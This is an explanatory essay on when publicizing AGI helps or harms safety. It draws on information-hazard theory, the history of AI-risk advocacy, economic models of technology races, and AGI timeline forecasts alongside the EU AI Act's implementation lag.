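# When raising the salience of AGI helps and when it harms: timelines, race intensity, agreement and audience

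## What is AGI salience, and why might raising it do harm?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. AGI salience is how prominent AGI and its stakes are in the minds of the public, policymakers, investors and developers. Raising it can build support for governing AGI, but can also persuade companies and states to hurry to build AGI. Partly for that reason, many of the people most worried about AGI kept fairly quiet for much of the 2010s.

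Writers define AGI differently. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes systems that efficiently perform many or even all of the mental tasks that people do. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) refers to general powers of reasoning beyond the human level. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, prefers the term "transformative AI" and defines it by its effect, a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The choice of definition can shift a forecast by years, but it matters less for arguments about publicity, since all three describe something very valuable to whoever has it.

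Someone can know about AGI without it being salient to them. For example, a finance minister may have known the phrase "artificial general intelligence" since university but never considered it when setting a budget. AGI becomes more salient to her when she starts taking it into account.

Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AGI exists. They vary a lot, even among close colleagues. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that has worked on the dangers of AGI since the early 2000s, polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) reports a median answer of nine years and a mean of 14.6, with one researcher answering 52.

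A technology race starts when several developers or states each want to reach the same technology first and think that coming second would hurt them badly. The race's intensity is how much money, caution and cooperation they give up to win.

### Three messages that travel together

Publicity about AGI usually includes some combination of the claims that AGI is near, that it confers power, and that it is dangerous. None of these claims implies the others. Someone can think AGI is five years away but expect little more than useful office software, or think it would transform the world order but not expect it this century.

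Believing that AGI is near makes a person's other beliefs about it more urgent but doesn't by itself favor any course of action, whereas believing that it will be powerful usually makes people want to build it. Karnofsky's *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023) gives an example. You want a friend to worry about AI, so you first explain how powerful it could soon become, because the danger makes no sense without that. The power is easier to grasp than the danger, so the friend takes in only the power and sets out to make sure that the right country builds AI first. In Karnofsky's terms, the friend has picked up the "competition frame" (will the right people get there first?) and missed the "caution frame" (will haste make everybody lose?).

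Adding the word "dangerous" doesn't reliably fix this, because people hear "dangerous" as "powerful and important". People who fear that a rival will use a dangerous technology have a reason to build it faster, and they have a reason to slow down only if building it endangers them too. Bostrom recalls that many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they understood how dangerous the atomic bomb would be and feared that Hitler might get it first. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a remark by an elected official who calls AI the biggest technological threat since the atomic bomb. That comparison could persuade a listener either to slow down or to hurry.

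A toy game makes the point with numbers. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, imagines two players who each choose whether to build. Building costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is ten units. But if anyone builds, there is some chance of a catastrophe that costs both players ten. The payoffs to one player come out like this:

| One player's choice | No chance of catastrophe | Even chance | Certain catastrophe |
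|---|---|---|---|
| Builds, rival holds back | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Holds back, rival holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds, rival builds | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| Holds back, rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |

In this game, each player's best choice depends on the chance of catastrophe. Below 45%, building is better whatever the rival does, as in the classic arms race. Between 45% and 90%, the best move is to copy the rival. Above 90%, holding back is better whatever the rival does.

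Grace says she made the numbers up, and extinction would be much worse than losing ten times a research budget, so the values of the two thresholds are not meaningful. She concludes that AI is not obviously an arms race. But the game also shows that if a warning convinces an audience of the prize and only faintly of the danger, that audience still has every reason to build.

### Two chains from the same news

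Raising the salience of AGI could help if enough people become concerned and demand political action. Legislators might then pass rules, or governments reach agreements, that change what developers do. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI argues that elected policymakers want to please their constituents, so public calls for regulation make it more likely. Grace describes a less formal process that needs no treaty. If people broadly condemn risky AI work, that condemnation gradually influences job choices, company policies and national laws, and countries with similar interests may adopt similar rules without negotiating.

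Either version can fail at any step. People may be fascinated by AGI without being concerned about it. Legislators may bargain a strong demand down to a weak law, which is what MIRI expects of most legislation on the subject. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that talk of AGI makes the technology seem inevitable, which gives governments an excuse not to act.

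The same article or interview can also do harm if it convinces an investor, a chief executive or a defence ministry that AGI is worth more, or is closer, than they had thought. They then put money into existing labs and new ones. Each developer now has more rivals, and a developer who worries about coming second has a reason to cut testing and ship sooner. The spending also makes news, which can convince more investors and start the cycle again.

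The most cited case of this is Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Its warning partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). Karnofsky writes that he has seen something like his story of the friend happen in "multiple significant instances", but says he shouldn't give examples. He is well placed to know, but outsiders can't check his claim. He worries most about national security officials, whose culture he sees as preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries.

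### Attention as a hazard

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, explained in a 2011 paper how repeating a well-known idea might do harm. Three years later, his own book became the standard example. In the paper, he defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorts these hazards by how the information passes from one person to another.

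Some information hazards depend on the content itself. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can come from a general idea alone, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to start others working on it. Other hazards depend on how the information is conveyed. People copy a harmful example (a template hazard), infer something from the fact that a person is discussing a subject at all (a signalling hazard), or react to a vivid description in a way they wouldn't react to a dry one (an evocation hazard).

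The sixth is the attention hazard, which requires no new information. Bostrom explains that somebody who wants to do harm has more ways to do it than he can investigate. If defenders talk constantly about viral weapons, they show him where to look, even if every fact they mention is already public. The better the defenders are at identifying their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their discussion is to him. Bostrom uses the word "salience" for what the extra discussion adds.

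AGI fits this description quite well. Writers have speculated about it in print for decades, but a government with a research budget still has to choose among hundreds of technologies. When many experts warn that one of them matters more than all the rest, that choice becomes much easier. A laboratory that demonstrates a startling new system creates an idea hazard, because it shows that something can be done. A campaigner who warns about that system a week later only draws more attention to it.

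The fit isn't perfect, because Bostrom's searcher means harm, while the investor who reads a warning and funds a lab may sincerely hope to make AGI safe. Bostrom has a separate category for this, the development hazard, in which progress itself has bad consequences whether or not anyone has an enemy in mind.

His typology catalogues the harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness, and he did not offer it as a case for silence. He notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, as when the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, and made it a bestseller. And when the danger comes from partial information, the remedy may be to provide more. Karnofsky gives much the same advice about AGI. He wants people to explain how an AI system could turn on the people who built it, rather than spread the claim that AI is powerful and imminent in isolation.

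### From reticence to campaigning

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gathered leading AI builders in Puerto Rico. To encourage candour, it barred the media and promised that nobody's remarks would be shared without permission. An open letter on research priorities did go out to the public. One of its organisers complained in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) that within a day the media had described it as "apocalyptic" and a warning of a robot uprising.

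*AGI and Mainstream Culture*, a forum post from about 2017 prompted by two episodes of *Doctor Who*, argues that anyone who wants to avoid an arms race, and so give safety research time to catch up, should try to keep AGI issues from becoming mainstream. Looking back, *Transformer* describes a field that worked for years through researchers, executives and the policymakers it could reach directly, partly from fear that public attention would set off a race.

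Even people who did publish took precautions. In 2021, Karnofsky's *Call to Vigilance* ended a long series of essays on advanced AI without the usual call to action, because it was unclear which actions would help and which would harm. He later explained that he had raised the danger of misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers never intended) before discussing how soon advanced AI might arrive, and that he had accepted podcast invitations but not sought them. He had also chosen the title "most important century" in the hope that such a long time frame would excite the wrong readers less.

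Grace, writing in December 2022 about what she agreed was a "quasi-taboo" on slowing AI down, lists several motives besides fear of a race. People had friends in the AI companies and didn't want to seem to betray them. Some disliked looking like Luddites, and many thought worldwide coordination was hopeless. The caution could also extend beyond publicity to research. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* complains that safety researchers had become afraid to publish even their safety work.

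OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, credits developments like this with a shift in what people were willing to discuss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote an article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide halt to large training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week in March 2023. The heads of DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The majority leader of the US Senate opened a forum there by asking those present for their odds of a doomsday scenario. Until then, MIRI had aimed its outreach mostly at technical people who might do relevant work. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* named broad public communication and policy change as the organization's top priority, and the following month MIRI asked those who had "largely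 kept silent" to start talking to friends and family.

Campaigners have since begun protesting in the street, in small numbers. A March 2026 protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer. Some in the field still oppose a mass movement, but the worry Transformer reports from the commentator Anton Leicht is that popular causes would crowd out the gravest risks, rather than that a movement would start a race.

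### Added attention

The effects of publicity are hard to judge from the events of 2023. An impressive product first drew the public's attention to AI, and campaigners then reached people who were already interested. Campaigning therefore can't explain all the concern or investment that followed.

Decisions about publicity should depend on added attention, meaning the attention an act causes beyond what would have come anyway. If a campaign convinces a legislator this year, and a new AI system would have convinced them next year, the campaign has added one year of concern. Harm is counted the same way. If the campaign wins over an investor six months before the next product launch would have, it is responsible for six months of that investor's money. These effects may still be substantial, because a law can set a precedent and early money can speed up the arrival of the systems that would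 have drawn the attention. But both are much smaller than the totals people tend to argue about.

*Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, a forum post about the points at which a group becomes aware of the risk, makes a similar distinction. Raising the alarm might cause such a moment, or might only make it happen sooner. The post adds that some groups may never have one, so publicity could matter most for groups that AI progress alone would not have alarmed.

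Opinions differ on how much awareness of AGI would have developed without efforts to raise it. *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI* suggests that dramatic evidence of real AGI might change public beliefs quickly, as happened with COVID. If so, much of the earlier persuasion only brings forward a change that would have happened anyway. Karnofsky thinks that without any awareness-raising, there would be almost no awareness of the major risks and no community working on them. He grants that such a world might have more time before dangerous AI arrives, but still thinks it would be worse.

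Part of this disagreement is probably about what people learn about AGI rather than how much attention they pay to it. An impressive product shows everyone who tries it that AI is advancing and is worth money, but not why a more capable successor might escape its makers' control, at least until something visibly goes wrong. Without a campaign, then, attention is likely to focus more on how near and powerful AGI is than on its dangers. A campaign could change that balance even if it hardly changes the total amount of attention.

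Whether more attention to AGI helps or harms may depend on four conditions. The first is timelines, because passing a law and building a new laboratory both take time. The second is spare racing capacity, meaning how much harder the leading labs and states could race than they already do if they cared more about winning. The third is tractability, the chance that governments would reach and keep an international agreement if they put effort into one. The fourth is who responds to news of AGI's importance. Cautious actors mainly seek safeguards, delay or agreement, while aggressive actors mainly try to build or control AGI first.

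## How can more attention make a race more dangerous?

A race can get worse because the racers try harder or because more racers join. Gordon Tullock's simple economic model of a contest separates these two effects. Rivals compete for a prize by spending money they can't recover, win or lose, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A rival who spends 30 while the others spend 70 in total has a 30% chance of winning.

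Suppose that n identical rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each keeps spending until another dollar would raise their expected winnings by only a dollar. If everyone spends x, an extra dollar raises a rival's chance of winning by (n − 1)/(n²x). Multiplying that by V and setting the result equal to one gives x = (n − 1)V/n². Two rivals competing for a prize worth $100 therefore spend $25 each. If the news convinces them that the prize is worth $200, they spend $50 each.

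Now suppose that neither rival can spend more than 25, perhaps because nobody will sell them more chips. With a prize of 100 they already spend that much, so raising the prize to 200 doesn't change their spending. The race is saturated, meaning that the rivals have no spare racing capacity. But the bigger prize may attract a third rival with the same limit, which would raise total spending from 50 to 75. Say that joining costs 30. With a prize of 100, a newcomer can expect to make only about 11 before paying that cost, so it stays out. With a prize of 200 it can expect about 42, so it joins.

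Saturation therefore stops existing racers from racing harder, but new ones can still enter. How much this matters for AGI depends on how close the leading labs and states are to the limits of their money and computing power.

### Racing by cutting corners

In Tullock's contest, the only harm is the money the losers waste. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the risk of disaster. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random level of capability between zero and some maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety between zero and one. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

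Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s × e, where s is the safety level all the teams have settled on. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ/(en) is above one. So teams take fewer precautions when there are more of them or when they are more hostile. With more teams, each is less likely to be the winner whose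 carelessness causes the disaster, so it has less reason to be careful.

Teams that know more about capabilities behave differently. The authors' formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
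| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Attention could raise e by convincing each team that coming second would be intolerable, and could raise n by drawing in new teams. It can't change μ much, which reflects how far skill outweighs corner-cutting in building the technology. In this model, extra teams nearly always increase the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

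A new team can raise the risk even if it brings no new resources and only takes chips and staff from existing teams. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. It finds that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

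*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a sense of how large these effects might be. In the paper's model, each lab decides how much of its computing power to put into making AI more capable. Going slower gives safety research time to catch up, but the lab loses ground in a contest for a commercial prize. Gan starts from three labs that put half their computing power into capability research and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Neither figure is a measurement, and Gan sets the value of a head start so that the labs choose this pace.

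With two labs, the research share falls to 11% and the risk to 53%. With four, the labs put everything into research except a fixed 5% for safety, and the risk reaches 81%. Gan also keeps the number of labs at three and changes how much a head start improves a lab's odds. Halving this effect cuts the risk to 49%. Doubling it only raises the risk to 81%, because the labs hit the same 95% ceiling on research. The exact numbers depend heavily on the starting scenario, but the asymmetry makes sense because labs already near the ceiling can't put much more into research when they get more excited about winning.

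Adding a fifth lab leaves Gan's figure at 81%, but only because Gan assumes that extra labs don't add to the industry's total hazard at a given pace. If each lab adds its own hazard instead, the risk keeps rising with every entrant in the cases Gan calculates.

### Believing that the finish is near

News that AGI is close can change how developers race even if they already knew AGI was valuable. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race that lasts W rounds. In every round, the developers share an income, b, from the products they have built so far. Whoever finishes first gets a much larger prize, B.

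Careful developers pay c in each round to follow safety procedures, and move at speed 1. Careless ones skip the procedures and move at a higher speed, s. In each round, careless developers have a probability p_fo of being caught and losing that round's income. There is also a probability p_r that their shortcuts cause a disaster and they lose everything. A third kind of developer starts out careful, then copies what its rival did in the previous round. All three kinds tend to imitate whoever is doing well rather than work out the best strategy.

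The outcome depends on how the prize per round, B/W, compares with the income b. If B/W is much larger, someone can win the race soon and speed is decisive. The developers as a group are then better off being careful whenever p_r is above 1 − 1/s, but careful behaviour spreads only when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s). If careless developers are 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, careless developers take over even though all developers would do better if all were careful. With five developers instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 94%.

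If the prize is a long way off, developers live on the income from each round. Speed then hardly matters, and the chance of detection matters a lot. Careful developers usually do well, sometimes to the group's cost. With the authors' values for b and c and no monitoring, developers who match their rival's caution tend to displace careless ones once p_r passes 25%, though the group would earn more by cutting corners until p_r reached 50%. (This counts only the developers' own earnings, so it isn't an argument for taking risks with the public.)

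Publicity could make the prize (B) look larger and the number of rounds in the race (W) look smaller. In Han and colleagues' example, B is 10,000 and the income per round (b) is 4. A developer who expects the race to last 100,000 rounds values the prize at 0.1 per round, and cares mostly about its income. If it comes to expect 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round and the income matters little. Han and colleagues say that rhetoric about how close AGI is might strongly influence the race, but they leave that for future work.

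Once all the developers expect a short race, neither threshold depends on B, so hearing that AGI is even more valuable than they thought no longer changes what they do. Another entrant, however, still widens the range in which careless developers take over. The same pattern appears in Tullock's contest with a spending limit, though here the limit arises because speed already decides the outcome.

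The danger also depends on how certain the path to AGI looks. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adapts Armstrong and colleagues' model to a race between two states and adds an element of luck. The parameter m, for decisiveness, sets how reliably the state with the higher score wins. A state that is ahead by half a point wins 62% of the time when m is 1, and more than 99% of the time when m is 10. Cutting corners is more tempting when a small lead is enough to win, so the risk generally rises with m.

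The main example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was feasible, and the United States drastically increased its spending. But the United States had also entered the war by then, and that alone would explain much of the hurry.

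Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress may add to the risk, so the wording of a message about timelines could matter. Saying that AGI is near and that the leading labs know how to build it would raise people's estimate of m more than saying that AGI may be near but nobody knows which approach will work. The second message would still give a legislator much the same reason to prepare.

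### Knowing where rivals stand

In every row of the table above, the teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to make up for it. Two teams that know they are closely matched cut corners to beat each other.

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, decisiveness (m) determines which kind of knowledge is more dangerous. In their worked example, which has high enmity, the race is more dangerous when both states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, but only if m is above about 6. At lower values, openness makes the race safer, because states that are far apart in capability discover the gap and compete less, and states that are close together have less to gain from a small advantage.

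Openness about a rival's progress can either restrain a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and could have hundreds as early as 1959. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about Soviet production. By 1961 the Soviet Union had four such missiles and the United States had 40, so better information might have prevented a rushed build-up. In the satellite race, however, accurate information increased the pace. President Eisenhower had given the American programme a low priority, but he sped it up after the launch of Sputnik in October 1957 publicly proved that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead.

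A state that is behind isn't always more cautious than the leader. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Winning is worth 0, losing −e, and a disaster −1.

A state that is hopelessly behind tends to hold back, because taking risks wouldn't let it win. A state that is behind but has a decent chance of winning with cruder technology may take risks with safety if enmity is high. If that state catches up, it often becomes more careful, because it can achieve the same performance more safely. So attention to AGI might do the most harm when it leads a state that is far behind to get close enough to have a chance of winning, but not to catch up. Attention could also raise enmity,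 which never makes the race safer in this model.

Secrecy has a downside too, because it makes restraint harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. They can advance only as fast as safety knowledge allows, which the paper calls pacing, or race ahead and risk a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If a firm can develop a model in secret for a while, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes pacing harder to maintain. Public scrutiny of what labs are building internally could therefore help.

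Sharing research would do more than revealing how far each lab has got. Gan calculates that if every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. In practice, labs publish late and incompletely, and publication also helps foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out. Most publicity about AGI does not closely resemble either shared research or a report of each lab's progress. Labs can learn roughly where a competitor stands from a product launch, but almost nothing about that from an article on the risks of AGI.

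### When the news is about danger

The players in these models generally know the true costs and risks. Real labs and governments act on what they believe, and publicity can change their beliefs without changing the technology. News that makes AGI seem valuable or close pushes the models' parameters in different directions from news that makes it seem dangerous:

| Model | AGI seems more valuable or closer | AGI seems more dangerous |
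|---|---|---|
| Tullock's contest | Prize and number of rivals rise | Expected value of the prize falls |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Number of teams and enmity rise | Enmity falls |
| Han and colleagues | Prize and number of developers rise, rounds fall | Believed risk from carelessness rises |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Enmity and decisiveness rise | Enmity falls |
| Stafford and colleagues | Enmity rises | Enmity falls, believed risk of deploying rises |
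| Gan | Prize, value of a head start and number of labs rise | Believed hazard of going fast rises |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Profit from advancing rises | Believed hazard of going beyond what is safe rises |

A warning about disaster can lower enmity without making anyone friendlier. In the three models that use enmity, e is how much worse it is to lose to a rival than to win, divided by how much worse a disaster is than winning. A message that convinces a team that losing would be twice as bad doubles e, one that convinces it that a disaster would be twice as bad halves e, and one that does both leaves e unchanged. For two teams that know each other's capabilities, halving e from 1 cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%.

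In Han and colleagues' short race between two developers, raising the believed risk from 60% to 80% is enough for careful behaviour to spread. The same warning would fail with five developers, because the believed risk would have to pass 94%. More developers entering therefore makes the race more dangerous, and a warning has to be more convincing to work.

One example from Stafford and colleagues gives similar thresholds for two states with fairly low enmity. If the risk of disaster from deploying their most powerful technology is below about 17% per attempt, both states deploy it at every stage. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind holds off. Above 20%, neither deploys its most powerful version until it has fully mastered the technology. A real increase in danger makes states more cautious but also makes each attempt riskier, while a warning that corrects an underestimate adds caution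 without adding risk.

By the same logic, reassuring news can backfire. A modest improvement in safety may lead a state to deploy something it would otherwise have left alone. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to their old pace, but they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the result depends on the size of the hazard. When it is low, the firms can't sustain pacing. When it is high, racing regardless of what the other firm does is no longer an equilibrium. In between, each firm races if it expects the other to race no matter what, and paces if it expects the other to pace, much as players copied each other in the middle range of Grace's game. In that range, publicity may matter mostly by changing what each firm expects its rival to do. A campaign that describes a desperate race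 could make racing look inevitable even while it makes the danger clearer.

Saturation can also make a warning less effective. The two rivals in the earlier example can each spend at most 25. If they think the prize is worth 400, they would like to spend 100 each. A campaign might persuade them that there is an even chance the prize is worthless, so that they value it at 200 and would like to spend 50 each. That is still above their limit, so they keep spending 25. They only start to spend less once they value the prize at less than 100.

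A blog post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, illustrates this kind of doubt with a "Trojan horse race", in which several cities each try to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether it holds treasure or enemy agents. People who picture AGI this way may still think it matters enormously, but be less sure that they should want to get it first.

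### What the models assume

The four older models of dangerous races, from Armstrong and colleagues to Stafford and colleagues, fix the number of racers in advance, so they don't explain who joins. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their model also fixes budgets, and suggest that a better model would let states stay out, since most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme. Stafford and colleagues fix the rate at which states learn. These models can therefore show what happens if attention brings in another racer or makes losing seem worse, but not how often attention does either.

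They also assume that somebody wins. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that a race for AI has no finish line and that, because knowledge leaks, a leader who speeds up often helps its competitors catch up. If that is right, a head start is worth less than the racers think, and Gan's figures for a less decisive contest suggest they would be much safer if they realised this. But a government that believes in a finish line will hurry towards it even if there isn't one. Publicity that describes AGI as a single decisive event probably encourages that belief.

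Being first can be a disadvantage if rivals learn from the leader's mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can cause firms to deploy AI too early, but can also cause too few firms to enter, because each waits for others to experiment. More attention wouldn't necessarily start a rush in a market like that.

Another common assumption is that making AI safer slows its development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same assumption, and argues that a race in which every party puts enormous value on being first would leave less time and fewer resources for safety research. The assumption is clearly right for precautions such as long testing before release. It is weaker for research that makes a system more reliable, because customers also want reliability.

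Some models also leave out the money and researchers that publicity about the dangers of AGI may bring into safety work. Fudenberg and Koh treat the rate of safety progress as fixed, as does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which lists this among its limitations. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, so including this effect of publicity would strengthen the case for raising the alarm.

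Most of the models assume rational racers, but a race can be dangerous without that assumption. Han and colleagues' developers only imitate success, and they still get stuck in an outcome that is worse for all of them. Some mistakes would slow a race. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) finds that when rivals overestimate the effect of their own effort, the result depends on how many rivals there are and how overconfident they are. In the simple contest for a prize of 100, two rivals who each think their spending counts double will spend about 22 each instead of 25, because each already feels likely to win. With three rivals, the same mistake raises each one's spending from about 22 to 25.

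Real people also differ from one another more than the players in a model do. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two companies choose each round between a safe step and an unsafe one that takes them 50% further. Each unsafe step adds to the chance of losing everything at the end. People played this game in more varied ways than frontier language models, which tended towards extreme strategies. That variety is a problem if reckless developers win races. Han and colleagues explain that a larger field is more dangerous because it is more likely to include at least one careless developer, who then finishes first.

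## Does raising attention help more when AGI is near or far off?

Publicity about AGI takes time to have an effect, good or bad. Legislators who become worried today still have to write a law, pass it and wait for it to apply, and investors who become excited today still have to find chips, electricity and staff. If AGI arrives before either group has finished, their response makes little difference. The value of raising attention therefore depends on how soon AGI arrives compared with these two delays.

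### Where the forecasts stand

Forecasts from 2026 put AGI anywhere from about two years away to more than twenty. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, is near the early end. It became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superhuman. One of the milestones the group forecasts is an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Another is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which the group treats as AGI and which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

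In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave median dates for the Automated Coder of mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland), both more than a year earlier than their estimates three months before. The group's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), gives most weight to how much AI already speeds up programmers. In its simplest version, Kokotajlo estimates that programmers at the leading companies work twice as fast with AI, a gain of 1 over working unaided, and that this gain doubles every five months. He thinks an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up, or a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which points to May 2028. If the gain doubled every eight months instead, the date would be mid-2029.

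Methods based on company revenue and on the length of tasks AI can complete give similar dates, though the forecasters admit they may have subconsciously chosen inputs that fit their existing views. According to a reader's comment on the update on the AI Futures Project's blog, Kokotajlo's median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI is November 2028.

These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. For anyone deciding whether to campaign for regulation, they therefore estimate when AGI would arrive if the campaign failed.

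A user named Anthony (2020) opened a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about when someone will announce the first general AI system. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another site, lists criteria that include passing a two-hour Turing test, in which the system exchanges text, images and audio with people trying to expose it as a machine. The median forecast has moved a good deal. It was June 2033 in October 2025 and November 2030 at another point, apparently in mid-2026. Another reader of the August update reported a median of February 2033 on 4 September 2026.

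The experts surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expect a longer wait. The survey defines AGI as AI that is on sale, costs at most five times as much as human labour, and outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, gave 2047.

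That panel may be too conservative. In April and May 2026, its experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, a group that measures this, reported a model that could do 3.1-hour tasks.

The philosopher Toby Ord falls in between. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) gives a median of 2038 but thinks people should plan for a wide range of dates rather than pick one. His 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

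| Forecast | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2028 |
| Metaculus, September 2026 | One system that passes a set of tests, including a long Turing test | February 2033 |
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the pace of science and technology | 2038 |
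| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Affordable AI that outperforms most professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |

These differences in definition explain only part of the spread. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, found that every group of forecasters had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none of the forecasts seemed especially reliable.

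### How long rules take

The European Union's AI Act is a well-documented example of policy lag, the time from concern to a rule that changes behaviour. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024), the Commission proposed the law in April 2021, and the Parliament and Council agreed on it in December 2023. The law then applied in stages, which the Belgian regulator BIPT set out in *Application of the AI Act*. The rules on "high-risk" systems took the longest to apply.

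In 2026 the EU made that wait longer. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* records final approval on 29 June, and the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirmed a month later that the delay was in force. The official reason, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, is that the technical standards and other support companies need to comply should be ready first.

| Stage of the AI Act | Date | Years since proposal |
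|---|---|---|
| Law enters into force | August 2024 | 3.3 |
| Bans on certain uses apply | February 2025 | 3.8 |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 4.3 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 6.6 |
| Rules for high-risk systems in products apply | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 7.3 |

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which matter most to companies trying to build AGI, took a little over four years from the proposal. The full lag is longer, because officials were already concerned before they published the proposal. But the Act covers everything from spam filters to safety parts in machinery, and a narrow law on a few large developers might pass faster.

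In the United States, the process has barely started. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, almost eighteen months after *AI 2027* came out. That month Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted Paul Williams of the Center for Public Enterprise complaining that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months.

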